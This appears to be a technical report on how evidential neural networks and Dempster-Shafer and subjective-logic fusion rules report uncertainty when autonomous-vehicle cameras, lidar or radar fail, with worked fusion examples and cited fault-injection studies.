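# Evidential and belief-function uncertainty for autonomous vehicles when sensors fail

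## Two kinds of uncertainty and the ways a vehicle's sensors fail

An autonomous vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and software uses the measurements to identify objects and free space, then to steer and brake. Much of this software consists of neural networks, which produce an answer for any input, including input from a broken sensor. Evidential and belief-function methods attach to each answer a measure of how well supported it is. Some are neural networks that output a distribution over their own predictions. Others are rules for combining evidence from several sensors, drawn from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, or from its descendant, subjective logic. All of these methods are meant to measure the noise in the data separately from the system's lack of knowledge.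 A vehicle could use the second measure to discount a failed sensor, slow down or hand over to a driver, but only if that measure rises when a sensor fails.

Suppose a car is following a bend at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) when its lidar stops delivering data. At ten scans a second, a common rate, the car travels three meters for each missed scan. The steering network still computes a steering angle, but from an empty point cloud, a list of laser returns with no entries. The controller needs a report that the steering estimate has become unreliable and that the lidar is the reason. It should then steer by the cameras, slow down gently, and either ask the driver to take over or look for a safe place to stop. Braking hard in the bend could cause a crash, and according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), an aggressive evasive maneuver on degraded perception may be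 more dangerous than simply decelerating.

### Data noise and model ignorance

Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is uncertainty in the outcome itself, and more training data would not remove it. A pedestrian 80 meters away covers only a few pixels of a camera image, too few to determine the distance to within a meter, however many pedestrians the network saw in training. Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. A network that learned to steer on dry Californian roads has high model ignorance on its first snow-covered road, even if the camera image is sharp.

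An ordinary classifier does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If it gives a shape ahead a 50% chance of being a pedestrian and a 50% chance of being a signpost, it may have seen thousands of such shapes, half of them pedestrians, or it may never have seen anything like this one. The usual confidence score does not distinguish these cases. It is also a poor guide to sensor health. *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share their perception, notes that confidence often fails to reflect how reliable the underlying sensor evidence is.

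The difference matters to a controller because noise has a standard remedy, a safety margin. The *Sensor-Centric Survey* gives the usual formula for passing an obstacle:

d_safe = d_nom + k(ε) · σ

Here d_nom is the normal clearance, σ is the standard deviation of the obstacle's estimated position, and k depends on the collision probability ε that designers will accept. For ε = 2.5% and bell-shaped errors, k is 1.96, so σ = 0.2 meters adds about 0.4 meters of clearance. If the shape of the error distribution is unknown, designers can use a cautious bound, k = √((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 6.2 and raises the extra clearance to 1.25 meters.

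The survey puts both kinds of uncertainty into the same σ. That seems workable while ignorance is modest. But a network is likely to get σ wrong on input unlike its training data, and a safety margin set as a multiple of σ then gives no assurance. This is a reason to treat the two separately, keeping a margin for noise and responding to ignorance by giving the source less weight, slowing down or handing over control. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an autonomous racing car that applies this idea by slowing down when its perception network is uncertain about an unfamiliar road layout.

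The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of medical pulse signals, cites evidence that common methods produce significantly correlated estimates of the two. Some correlation is inevitable because very noisy examples also tend to be rare in training data.

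The split between data noise and model ignorance also depends on what the training data contained. Suppose engineers train the steering network on many drives with the lidar blanked out. Eventually, more such drives would not improve the network, but it still could not determine how far away an unlit obstacle is. It should therefore output high data noise and low model ignorance. Model ignorance should jump when the lidar dies only if the network saw few dead lidars in training, so a controller that monitors only one of the two measures could miss the failure.

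### What the software receives

Engineers usually sort sensor faults by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides them into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these, and supplies 94 software routines that inject them into recorded camera, lidar and radar data. But an uncertainty estimate depends on the data that arrive, which mostly don't reveal the cause. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one symptom can have several causes. It is therefore more useful here to sort failures by what reaches the software.

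Sometimes a sensor delivers no data. A crashed driver program or a cut cable leaves an empty point cloud or an all-zero radar frame. This is the easiest failure to catch, and a few lines of code that count laser returns could detect it without any theory of uncertainty.

Sometimes the data arrive corrupted, as when half an image is missing, fog scatters the laser light, or another car's lidar adds false points. Such input tends to look unlike the training data, so a good measure of model ignorance can rise in response.

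The data can also be plausible but wrong. A lidar may freeze and keep delivering its last good scan. Frames may arrive late, by up to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar and up to two seconds for radar in the toolkit from Possenti and colleagues. A pothole may knock the lidar out of line by a degree while the software goes on using the old alignment. In each case, every frame would look healthy on its own. Even a total failure can produce plausible data. When a camera stops sending data, the toolkit repeats its last healthy frame, whereas for a lidar it returns an empty point cloud.

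Finally, a working sensor may deliver accurate data from a scene or mounting position unlike those in the network's training data. Examples include an overturned truck, or the same model of lidar on a taller vehicle, with its new position correctly entered in the software so that its measurements remain accurate. This is unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input, not a sensor failure. Slowing down is still sensible, but distrusting the sensor would discard accurate data.

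Plausible but wrong data are the hardest of these to handle. Model ignorance measures roughly how far an input lies from what the network learned. A frozen scan of an ordinary street is close to what the network learned, so measured ignorance should not rise. Only a comparison with another sensor or with the car's own motion can expose the fault, and a contradiction between two sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong.

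Even small errors of this kind can do harm. The *Sensor-Centric Survey* gives the example of a one-degree rotation between camera and lidar, which shifts objects sideways by 1.75 meters at a range of 100 meters. The perception software then pairs a pedestrian in the image with the wrong laser points. Because the measurements look consistent, the tracking software reports a small position error, and the planner accepts a gap that is too tight. Slow misalignment, which Possenti and colleagues call "particularly insidious", is worse in one respect, because the sensors drift apart while everything keeps running.

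In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected faults into Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system that fuses camera and lidar. They ran 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and counted a safety violation only if the same scenario was safe without the fault. On average, tilting the lidar caused violations in 95 scenarios, shifting it in 90.6, and removing laser beams in 60.8. Tilting the camera caused violations in only 0.6, because the lidar still supplied the distances. The team then tried to reproduce a sample of the violations on a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of road users, and about 80% of those from a tilted or shifted lidar recurred.

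These figures come from a search for the most harmful settings of each fault, so they show how vulnerable Apollo is, not how often such faults lead to crashes on the road. Errors that are easy to see in the data can also be harmful. Electromagnetic interference, which visibly corrupts the point cloud, reached 87.4. A misaligned lidar also does serious damage, but it gives a single-sensor check much less to detect. Tian and colleagues measured driving behavior, not uncertainty.

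### The usual estimates and their cost

Most of this research uses ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as the baselines for estimating model ignorance. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one trained network by running it many times on the same input, each time with a different random part switched off. *CLEAR* (2025) describes it as an ensemble formed only after training. In both methods, the average of the predicted variances gives the data noise and the variance across the predictions gives the model ignorance, as *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) sets out for dropout.

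Suppose five networks predict a steering angle. If all five predict 10 degrees, give or take 4, the uncertainty is data noise. If they predict 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 degrees, each give or take half a degree, the uncertainty is nearly all model ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for classifiers, where ensemble members that all spread their probability across classes indicate noise, and members that are confident but disagree indicate ignorance.

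Running a network several times for each prediction can take too long for driving. The *Sensor-Centric Survey* gives 100 to 200 milliseconds as the total time allowed between light entering the camera and a command at the wheels. A network that needs 30 milliseconds per run would take 300 milliseconds for ten runs in a row, and running ten copies in parallel would take ten times the hardware. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes repeated runs as unattractive for driving for this reason. Avoiding repeated runs is the main reason for using single-pass methods such as evidential networks, which output the parameters of a distribution over their own predictions in one run.

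### When an uncertainty estimate tracks failure

An uncertainty estimate tracks failure if the model ignorance it reports rises when a sensor fails or the input is unfamiliar, and stays low otherwise. Four checks test this for a vehicle that will act on the estimate.

The uncertainty estimate has to rise when a sensor fails, and this needs a separate test for each way a sensor can fail. A method that reacts to an empty point cloud may not react to a frozen one.

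The estimated uncertainty also has to stay low when the sensors are working properly. At ten frames a second, a false alarm on 1% of frames means one every ten seconds on average, too many for any driver or controller to act on them all.

Uncertainty should rise for the failed sensor, not for all of them. Fault engineers distinguish detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from isolation, which locates the fault. The car in the bend needs both to keep steering by its cameras. A car with more sensors faces this problem more often. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of n sensors fails as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance for each. The *Sensor-Centric Survey* lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's current robotaxi. If each sensor had a 1% chance of failing, a figure made up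 for illustration, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 21%.

Faults are hard to isolate because they spread. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) observes that a fault early in the perception software travels through the later stages. A network that blends camera and lidar features before computing its uncertainty produces only one uncertainty value for both sensors. Fusion can also hide a fault, because a system can compensate for a bad sensor without identifying it.

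Lastly, the number has to rise early enough to change the control action. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) shows that a correct signal can come too late to be useful. In one run in night-time rain, the car needed 25.55 meters to stop, and at that distance the system's confidence in a stop sign was still negligible. It reached about 0.68 at 16.55 meters, nine meters after the car needed to start braking.

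Regulators have found both missing and late warnings in crashes on public roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. Tesla had installed software to detect degraded camera views. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognize glare or airborne obstructions, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". By Tesla's analysis, a later update to that software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The agency has since widened the investigation to 3.2 million vehicles, as Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reported. The case does not involve evidential methods, but any uncertainty estimate meant to trigger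 a warning must also recognize degraded sensing and do so in time.

Published tests rarely measure all four properties directly. The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed or unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC covers the rise on failure and the low value on healthy input together, but it does not show which sensor failed, how soon the uncertainty rose, or the threshold at which a car should act.

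Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated system gives a 10% chance of failure, failure should follow about 10% of the time. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports that, across 113,000 simulated driving episodes, failures rose from 1.01% in the tenth of episodes with the lowest dropout uncertainty to 14.96% in the tenth with the highest. After a simple conversion of uncertainty into probabilities, predicted and actual failure rates differed by 0.014 on average. Dropout uncertainty can therefore track how difficult a traffic situation is, which is different from tracking whether a sensor is working.

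Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) measures accuracy, not uncertainty, in tasks where a network labels every pixel or patch of ground. It divides the area where the predicted and true labels for a class overlap by the area that either covers, then averages this ratio over all classes. In a test that removes a sensor, the fall in mIoU shows how much accuracy the network lost, which gives some idea of how much its reported uncertainty should have risen.

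## Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic: what fusion rules do with a faulty sensor

Fusion rules combine several sensors' reports about one question. Separate software first converts each sensor's data, such as images or point clouds, into a few numbers. The rule uses only those numbers, so it can respond to a failure only if the failure shows in them. The question of whether one patch of road ahead is occupied or free is enough to compare the main rules.

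### Belief assigned to sets of answers

Write Ω = {occupied, free} for the set of all possible answers. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mass function m divides one unit of belief among the subsets of Ω and gives nothing to the empty set:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, summed over all A ⊆ Ω

Suppose the camera's mass function is m(occupied) = 0.8, m(free) = 0.1 and m(Ω) = 0.1. m(Ω) is the ignorance mass, the share of belief that the evidence does not assign to either answer. With more than two possible answers, belief can also go to a set containing some of them. For example, a blurred upright figure might justify a mass of 0.6 on {pedestrian, cyclist} without favoring either.

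Two sums turn masses into a lower and an upper bound for each answer. Belief counts everything that implies A, and plausibility counts everything compatible with A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap A

For the camera, "occupied" has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.9, and the difference of 0.1 is the ignorance mass. A mass function also distinguishes between two situations in which an ordinary classifier would output 50-50. Evenly split evidence puts a mass of 0.5 on each answer, while a lack of evidence puts all the mass on Ω.

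The idea comes from a statistics paper, *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967), which starts from a mapping that links each state in one space to a set of states in another. For a lidar, the first space could be its condition, working or broken, and the second the state of the road. If the lidar works with probability 0.9 and reports free road, the working condition maps to {free}. The broken condition maps to Ω, because a broken lidar's report is compatible with either state of the road. This gives a mass of 0.9 to {free} and 0.1 to Ω.

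Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on this in a 1976 book. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) recounts the book's origins and aftermath. Researchers still disagree about what the masses mean. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations that share the name Dempster-Shafer theory, and blames the shared name for most of the confusion and errors in the literature. This report uses the working-or-broken reading below because it fits sensors and makes the formulas easy to check.

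### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass of one source by every mass of the other and assigns each product to the answers that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common. Their products add up to the conflict κ, which the rule discards before scaling up the rest so that it again sums to 1:

κ = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) / (1 − κ) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

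A lidar that sends no data has an ignorance mass of 1. Fusion then multiplies each of the camera's masses by 1, so the result equals the camera's report. This behavior is sensible and needs no separate fault detector.

Now let the lidar be confidently wrong, with 0 on occupied, 0.9 on free and 0.1 on Ω. The products are:

| | Lidar: free (0.9) | Lidar: Ω (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: occupied (0.8) | 0.72, contradiction | 0.08 to occupied |
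| Camera: free (0.1) | 0.09 to free | 0.01 to free |
| Camera: Ω (0.1) | 0.09 to free | 0.01 to Ω |

So κ = 0.72, and the rule divides the remaining masses by 0.28. The fused result is about 0.29 for occupied, 0.68 for free and 0.036 for Ω. The car would now lean toward driving into an obstacle, and the mass on Ω is about a third of what the camera alone reports.

The software that assigns the belief masses determines whether a dead lidar contributes no evidence or false evidence. A dead lidar produces no returns, but neither does a working lidar's beam when it hits nothing within range. If the software treats a missing return as evidence of free space, it will assign high belief to the whole road being clear when the point cloud is empty.

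### Why the ignorance mass falls when sensors disagree

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two ignorance masses. Only one product ever lands on Ω, the product of the two ignorance masses, so the fused ignorance is:

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − κ)

If belief sits only on single answers and on Ω, and b₁(x) and b₂(x) are the masses on answer x, the denominator is:

1 − κ = Σ b₁(x)b₂(x) + u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

The sum measures agreement, and the other terms add up every product in which at least one source contributes ignorance. In the example, the total is 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28.

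The fused ignorance is below u₁ if u₂ < 1 − κ. Substituting the expression for 1 − κ and canceling u₂ leaves the condition

Σ b₁(x)b₂(x) + u₁(1 − u₂) > 0

which holds whenever u₁ is above 0 and u₂ is below 1. The same argument works with the sources swapped. So if both ignorance masses lie strictly between 0 and 1, the fused ignorance is lower than either, however large the conflict. Even when the sources agree on nothing, it only reaches u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), which is 0.053 for two sources at 0.1. Putting belief on intermediate sets such as {pedestrian, cyclist} does not help, since overlapping sets can only make 1 − κ larger.

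In a worked example from *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018), two sources with ignorance masses of 0.01 and 0.09 support different answers so strongly that the conflict between them, κ, is about 0.90. Dempster's rule still returns an ignorance mass of 0.009, which is lower than that of either source.

The working-or-broken reading explains this. A sensor's ignorance mass is the probability that it supplied nothing usable, and the fused ignorance mass is the probability that neither sensor supplied anything usable. A contradiction is good evidence that one sensor is broken but poor evidence that both are. The probability that at least one supplied nothing usable is 0.19/0.28, or about 0.68. The fused masses do not include this probability, although it is much closer to what a controller needs.

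Comparing the fused ignorance mass with its normal value does not reliably detect a wrong lidar. The wrong lidar gives a fused ignorance of 0.036, about three times the 0.011 from a correct lidar with 0.9 on occupied and 0.1 on Ω. But a correct lidar with weaker evidence, 0.7 on occupied and 0.3 on Ω, gives 0.032, and no threshold would reliably separate that from 0.036. Software that uses Dempster's rule therefore has to read out κ separately, which is easy because the rule already computes it.

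### Zadeh's objection and where to put the conflict

The best-known criticism of Dempster's rule is that it can give full belief to a conclusion that every source considers very unlikely. In a 1984 review of Shafer's book, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors. One gives 0.99 to a first disease and 0.01 to a second, and the other gives 0.99 to a third disease and 0.01 to the second. Dempster's rule gives the second disease a belief of 1 because it is the only one that neither doctor rules out. After normalization, the result does not show that the conflict between the doctors was 0.9999.

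Jøsang replies that the rule suits a different kind of problem. If two friends were choosing one of three films to watch together, instead of two doctors diagnosing one of three diseases, the second film would be the right choice because it is the only one both accept. On this view, the rule combines constraints and assumes that "belief arguments must not be wrong". That seems a serious problem for a vehicle, because the assumption rules out the sensor faults that the vehicle needs to detect.

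Another reply is that no source should assign an exact zero. Jøsang also works the film example with each friend moving 0.01 of mass from their favorite film to ignorance. The first and third films then get 0.49 each and the second only 0.015, which is reasonable. But the combined ignorance is 0.005, half of what each friend started with, even though the conflict is 0.98, so the output still does not serve as a warning.

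Philippe Smets drew a different conclusion from Zadeh's example. His transferable belief model omits normalization and leaves the conflict on the empty set. In the sensor example, this gives 0.08 on occupied, 0.19 on free, 0.01 on Ω and 0.72 on ∅. Smets gave the mass on ∅ an open-world interpretation, in which the true answer may be missing from the list. An overturned truck could well produce such a conflict for a classifier whose only classes are cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The interpretation fits {occupied, free} poorly, because there is no third answer and a bad sensor is the likelier cause, but the 0.72 is a useful alarm in both cases.

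Ronald Yager proposed in 1987 to move the conflict to Ω:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A, for A ≠ Ω

m(Ω) = u₁u₂ + κ

For the camera and the wrong lidar, this gives masses of 0.08 for occupied, 0.19 for free and 0.73 for ignorance. The ignorance now rises when a sensor is wrong, so a controller designed to slow the vehicle at high ignorance would do so.

Yager's rule also raises ignorance when no sensor is faulty. Suppose both sensors give 0.45 to occupied, 0.45 to free and 0.1 to Ω because the patch is truly ambiguous. They agree perfectly, yet κ is 0.405, and the rule converts this data noise into ignorance, raising the mass on Ω from 0.1 to 0.415. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) treats lack of evidence and disagreement among alternatives as separate types of uncertainty, but Yager's rule adds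 them together.

With three sensors, Yager's result also depends on the order of fusion. If the third sensor is a radar with masses of 0.7 on occupied, 0.1 on free and 0.2 on Ω, fusing the camera and lidar first and the radar last gives an ignorance mass of 0.29. Fusing the faulty lidar last gives 0.73, and fusing all three in one step gives 0.86. A car whose sensors report at different rates would need a fixed policy on fusion order.

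### Discounting a suspect sensor

All of these rules treat the sources as equally trustworthy. Discounting, an operation from Shafer's book, changes a source's masses before fusion. If α is the source's reliability, from 0 to 1, the new masses are:

m′(A) = α · m(A) for A ≠ Ω

m′(Ω) = 1 − α + α · m(Ω)

At α = 1 the masses are unchanged, and at α = 0 the source contributes no evidence. Suppose a self-test lowers the faulty lidar's reliability to 0.5. Its masses become 0.45 on free and 0.55 on Ω, and Dempster's rule now correctly favours occupied, with 0.69 for occupied, 0.23 for free and 0.086 for Ω. In this example, any reliability below about 0.86 gives occupied more mass than free.

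Discounting can also raise the fused ignorance above that of the original inputs. If the camera and lidar are each given a reliability of 0.5, the fused ignorance is 0.37, compared with 0.1 for each sensor originally. This is still below each sensor's discounted ignorance of 0.55, as the formula requires, but it is high enough to act on. A system built on Dempster's rule can therefore report a failure through its ignorance mass if something outside the rule supplies α.

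### Opinions and counts of evidence

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps the same masses and adds a prior. An opinion consists of a belief b(x) in each answer, an ignorance mass u, and a base rate a(x), the prior probability of each answer. When software needs a single probability, it shares out the ignorance according to the base rates:

P(x) = b(x) + a(x) · u

Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, ties these numbers to counts of observations. If r(x) is the number of observations that support x, then:

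b(x) = r(x) / (W + Σ r) and u = W / (W + Σ r)

W is a constant, normally 2, that sets the weight of the prior. The camera's opinion corresponds to 16 observations of occupied and 2 of free. With no observations, u is 1.

The counts also define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities of the answers, with parameters r(x) + a(x)W. For the camera and an even prior, the parameters are 17 and 3, and the mean probability of occupied is 17/20 = 0.85, the same as P(occupied). More observations make the distribution narrower. The ignorance mass depends only on the total number of observations, so it does not reflect data noise, which shows up in how evenly the observations are split between the answers.

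Fusion becomes arithmetic on the counts. Cumulative fusion adds them, which Jøsang recommends when the observations are independent. The wrong lidar's opinion corresponds to 18 observations of free, so the totals are 16 for occupied and 20 for free. That gives beliefs of 0.42 and 0.53 and an ignorance mass of 2/38, or about 0.05. In terms of the masses:

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Dempster's rule reaches this value when the sources agree on nothing. The formula for fused ignorance does not include the beliefs, so a correct lidar and a wrong one with the same ignorance mass produce the same result. Disagreement shows up only as a more even split of belief, which looks like data noise.

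Averaging fusion is for sources whose observations are dependent, and it takes the mean of their counts. The means here are 8 and 10, which give beliefs of 0.40 and 0.50 and an ignorance mass of 0.10, from u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂). A silent lidar does affect the result, because including it in the average halves the camera's counts and raises the ignorance mass to 0.18. A variant called weighted fusion weights each source's counts by 1 − u when taking the mean, so a silent source has no influence.

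The result of averaging also depends on the number of steps. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* notes that fusing more than two sources is generally not well-defined for non-associative operators. Averaging camera, lidar and radar in one step gives an ignorance mass of 0.12. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the radar gives 0.13, because the radar then counts for half instead of a third.

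Jøsang also describes uncertainty maximization, which converts as much belief into ignorance as possible while keeping the probabilities P(x) unchanged. He suggests it for one-off questions on which confident witnesses contradict each other. Applied after cumulative fusion of the camera and the faulty lidar, it raises the ignorance mass from 0.05 to 0.89.

The table gives the fused ignorance for a camera with ignorance 0.1 and a lidar in each of three states. The correct lidar assigns a mass of 0.9 to "occupied" and 0.1 to Ω, and the base rates are equal.

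| Fusion rule | Correct lidar | Silent lidar | Wrong lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Yager | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Cumulative | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Averaging | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Weighted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative, then maximized | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Maximization has the same weakness as Yager's rule in a worse form, even though the last row looks like ideal tracking. Two healthy sensors that agree on 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would end up with an ignorance mass of 1. Maximization thus erases the difference between an ambiguous scene and a missing sensor, which the two numbers were meant to capture.

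Subjective logic discounts a source using an opinion about how far to trust it. In the cautious version, α is the belief that the source is reliable. In Jøsang's example, the source is trusted at 0.1, distrusted at 0.8 and unknown for the remaining 0.1. Discounting changes its report from 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty to 0.08, 0.01 and 0.91.

Another version sets α to the probability P that the source is reliable, which includes a share of the ignorance. With a base rate of 0.99, this version keeps 99% of the belief from a source with no track record. Jøsang warns about this case, and it could easily arise in a car. Lidars rarely fail, so their base rate of reliability is high, and a lidar that nobody has checked since the engine started would get nearly full trust.

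### Finding out which sensor is wrong

If the ignorance mass cannot signal disagreement, the conflict has to. As the ambiguous patch showed, κ is a flawed measure, because it can be 0.405 for two sensors in perfect agreement. Subjective logic offers a cleaner one, the degree of conflict:

DC = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)| · (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

It is 0 when the two opinions are identical or when either source provides no evidence. For the camera and the faulty lidar, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

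Exchanging the two sensors leaves κ and DC unchanged, so neither measure can identify the faulty one. The working-or-broken interpretation cannot identify it either. Given the contradiction, the probability that a sensor supplied nothing usable rises from u to u/(1 − κ), which is 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, for both the camera and the lidar. If the lidar had started at 0.2, its probability would now be twice the camera's, the same ratio as before the contradiction.

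Deciding which of two conflicting sensors to trust less requires something beyond the conflict itself, such as an assumption or a record of past reliability. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (Müller, Gabb and Buchholz, 2019) describes a fault monitor that takes the car's digital map as the reference and lowers its trust in a roadside sensor unit that conflicts with the map. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) uses prior trust, and contrasts fusing directly on that basis with first revising the trust in light of the conflict. If prior trust is equal, though, a symmetric measure gives no reason to lower trust in one sensor more than in the other. The conflict would still be a reason for the car to slow down, but the car would also have discounted its good camera.

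A third sensor, here a radar, makes it possible to identify an outlier by majority. The radar's degree of conflict is only 0.04 with the camera but 0.54 with the lidar. Each sensor's average conflict with the other two is 0.59 for the lidar, 0.34 for the camera and 0.29 for the radar, so the lidar is the outlier. *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks* extends the degree of conflict to many sources and uses majority tendencies to revise trust in each. The perception system ECoLaF, tested later, also derives its discounts from conflict.

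With a third sensor and no discounting, Dempster's rule applied to camera, lidar and radar gives 0.57 for occupied and 0.42 for free, so the correct answer, occupied, is narrowly ahead again. The ignorance mass drops to 0.014, even though two of the three sensors contradict the other one.

### Sensors that fail together

Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion both assume independent sources, and voting assumes that most sensors are right. Milan Daniel, a researcher on belief functions, lists dependence and source reliability among the frequently misunderstood points in belief combination. Even the advice on when sources are independent is not clear-cut. Jøsang's 2013 draft recommends adding the observations of two sensors that watch a process at different times, and averaging them if the sensors watch at the same time. By that test, observations from a camera and a lidar aimed at the same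 patch should be averaged. His later paper, however, recommends cumulative fusion for fingerprint, voice and face sensors that identify the same person. For a car, the deciding factor is probably whether the sensors' errors are independent.

The assumption can fail badly when a lidar freezes. Suppose the car fuses successive scans with Dempster's rule, and the lidar keeps repeating a scan that gives 0.9 to free and 0.1 to Ω. The belief in free is 0.99 after two scans and 0.999 after three, with an ignorance mass of 0.001. At ten scans a second, the belief rises this far in less than a third of a second, even though the later scans contain no new information. Cumulative fusion is slower, reaching an ignorance mass of 0.011 after ten scans, while averaging stays at 0.1. Müller and colleagues guard against this kind of double counting by discounting each new result according to the probability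 that it is independent of the earlier ones.

Software can also make inputs dependent when the sensors themselves are independent. *Compass* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Dempster's rule to find cracks in industrial structures when some of the input images are missing. Its network reconstructs the missing features from the remaining inputs and patterns learned in training, rather than treating the missing input as providing no evidence, and then fuses all of them. The accuracy is good, with an mIoU of 0.84 when 90% of the depth data are missing. But the evidence credited to the missing input comes largely from the others, so a low ignorance mass after fusion would not show that several sensors had confirmed the result.

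Weather can make several sensors fail at once. In fog, for example, the camera and the lidar might both miss an obstacle and each give 0.9 to free and 0.1 to Ω, while the radar still detects it. The radar would then have the highest average conflict, 0.54 against 0.27 for each of the others, and a majority vote would discount the only sensor that is right. Dempster's rule would give 0.97 to free. More cameras would make this worse, since low sun or fog affects them all. A car with only the camera and the lidar would get no warning, because their conflict is 0 and the fused ignorance mass is 0.01.

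## How an evidential neural network reports uncertainty

Fusion rules take each sensor's masses as given, and an evidential network is one way to produce them. It is an ordinary neural network with a different last layer and training loss (the score that training minimizes). Classification networks, which choose among categories such as pedestrian and cyclist, need a different distribution from regression networks, which estimate a quantity such as a steering angle or the distance to an obstacle.

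### Evidence for each class

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. Only the differences between the raw outputs affect the result, so the softmax discards their overall level. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced it with a function that sets negative outputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They called the result evidence, e_k for class k. With K classes:

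α_k = e_k + 1 and S = Σ α_k

b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S and P_k = α_k / S

The beliefs b_k and the ignorance mass u sum to 1, so they form an opinion in subjective logic. The α_k are the parameters of the matching Dirichlet distribution, and P_k is the predicted probability of class k.

The added 1 comes from the prior. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, trace it to setting the prior weight W equal to the number of classes K and sharing it equally among them. Subjective logic does not require W = K, and the choice affects the calculated ignorance. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give an ignorance of 10/50 = 0.2. With W = 2, the usual weight in subjective logic, the same evidence would give 2/42, or about 0.05.

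Suppose a network has to label an upright shape as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a signpost. With α = (2, 2, 2), S is 6 and the ignorance is 0.5. With α = (20, 20, 20), S is 60 and the ignorance is 0.05. Both outputs give each class a probability of one third, but (2, 2, 2) is meant to represent ignorance and (20, 20, 20) to represent noise. The Dirichlet distribution is narrower in the second case, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for each class probability instead of 0.18.

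K/S has no matching formula for data noise. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, get both quantities by splitting the variance of the predicted label. For a Dirichlet distribution, the split is:

total = 1 − Σ P_k², ignorance = Σ P_k(1 − P_k) / (S + 1), noise = total − ignorance

For (2, 2, 2), this gives an ignorance of 0.095 and a noise of 0.57. For (20, 20, 20), it gives an ignorance of 0.011 and a noise of 0.66. Ignorance is higher for (2, 2, 2), as it is with K/S, but the scale is very different, so a threshold set for one measure would not work for the other.

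### How training sets the amount of evidence

The training data contain only the correct class for each example, and no labels for how much evidence there should be. The loss has to induce a sensible amount. Sensoy and colleagues use the expected squared error between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

L = Σ [ (y_k − P_k)² + P_k(1 − P_k) / (S + 1) ]

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, which tended to produce excessive belief and less stable results.

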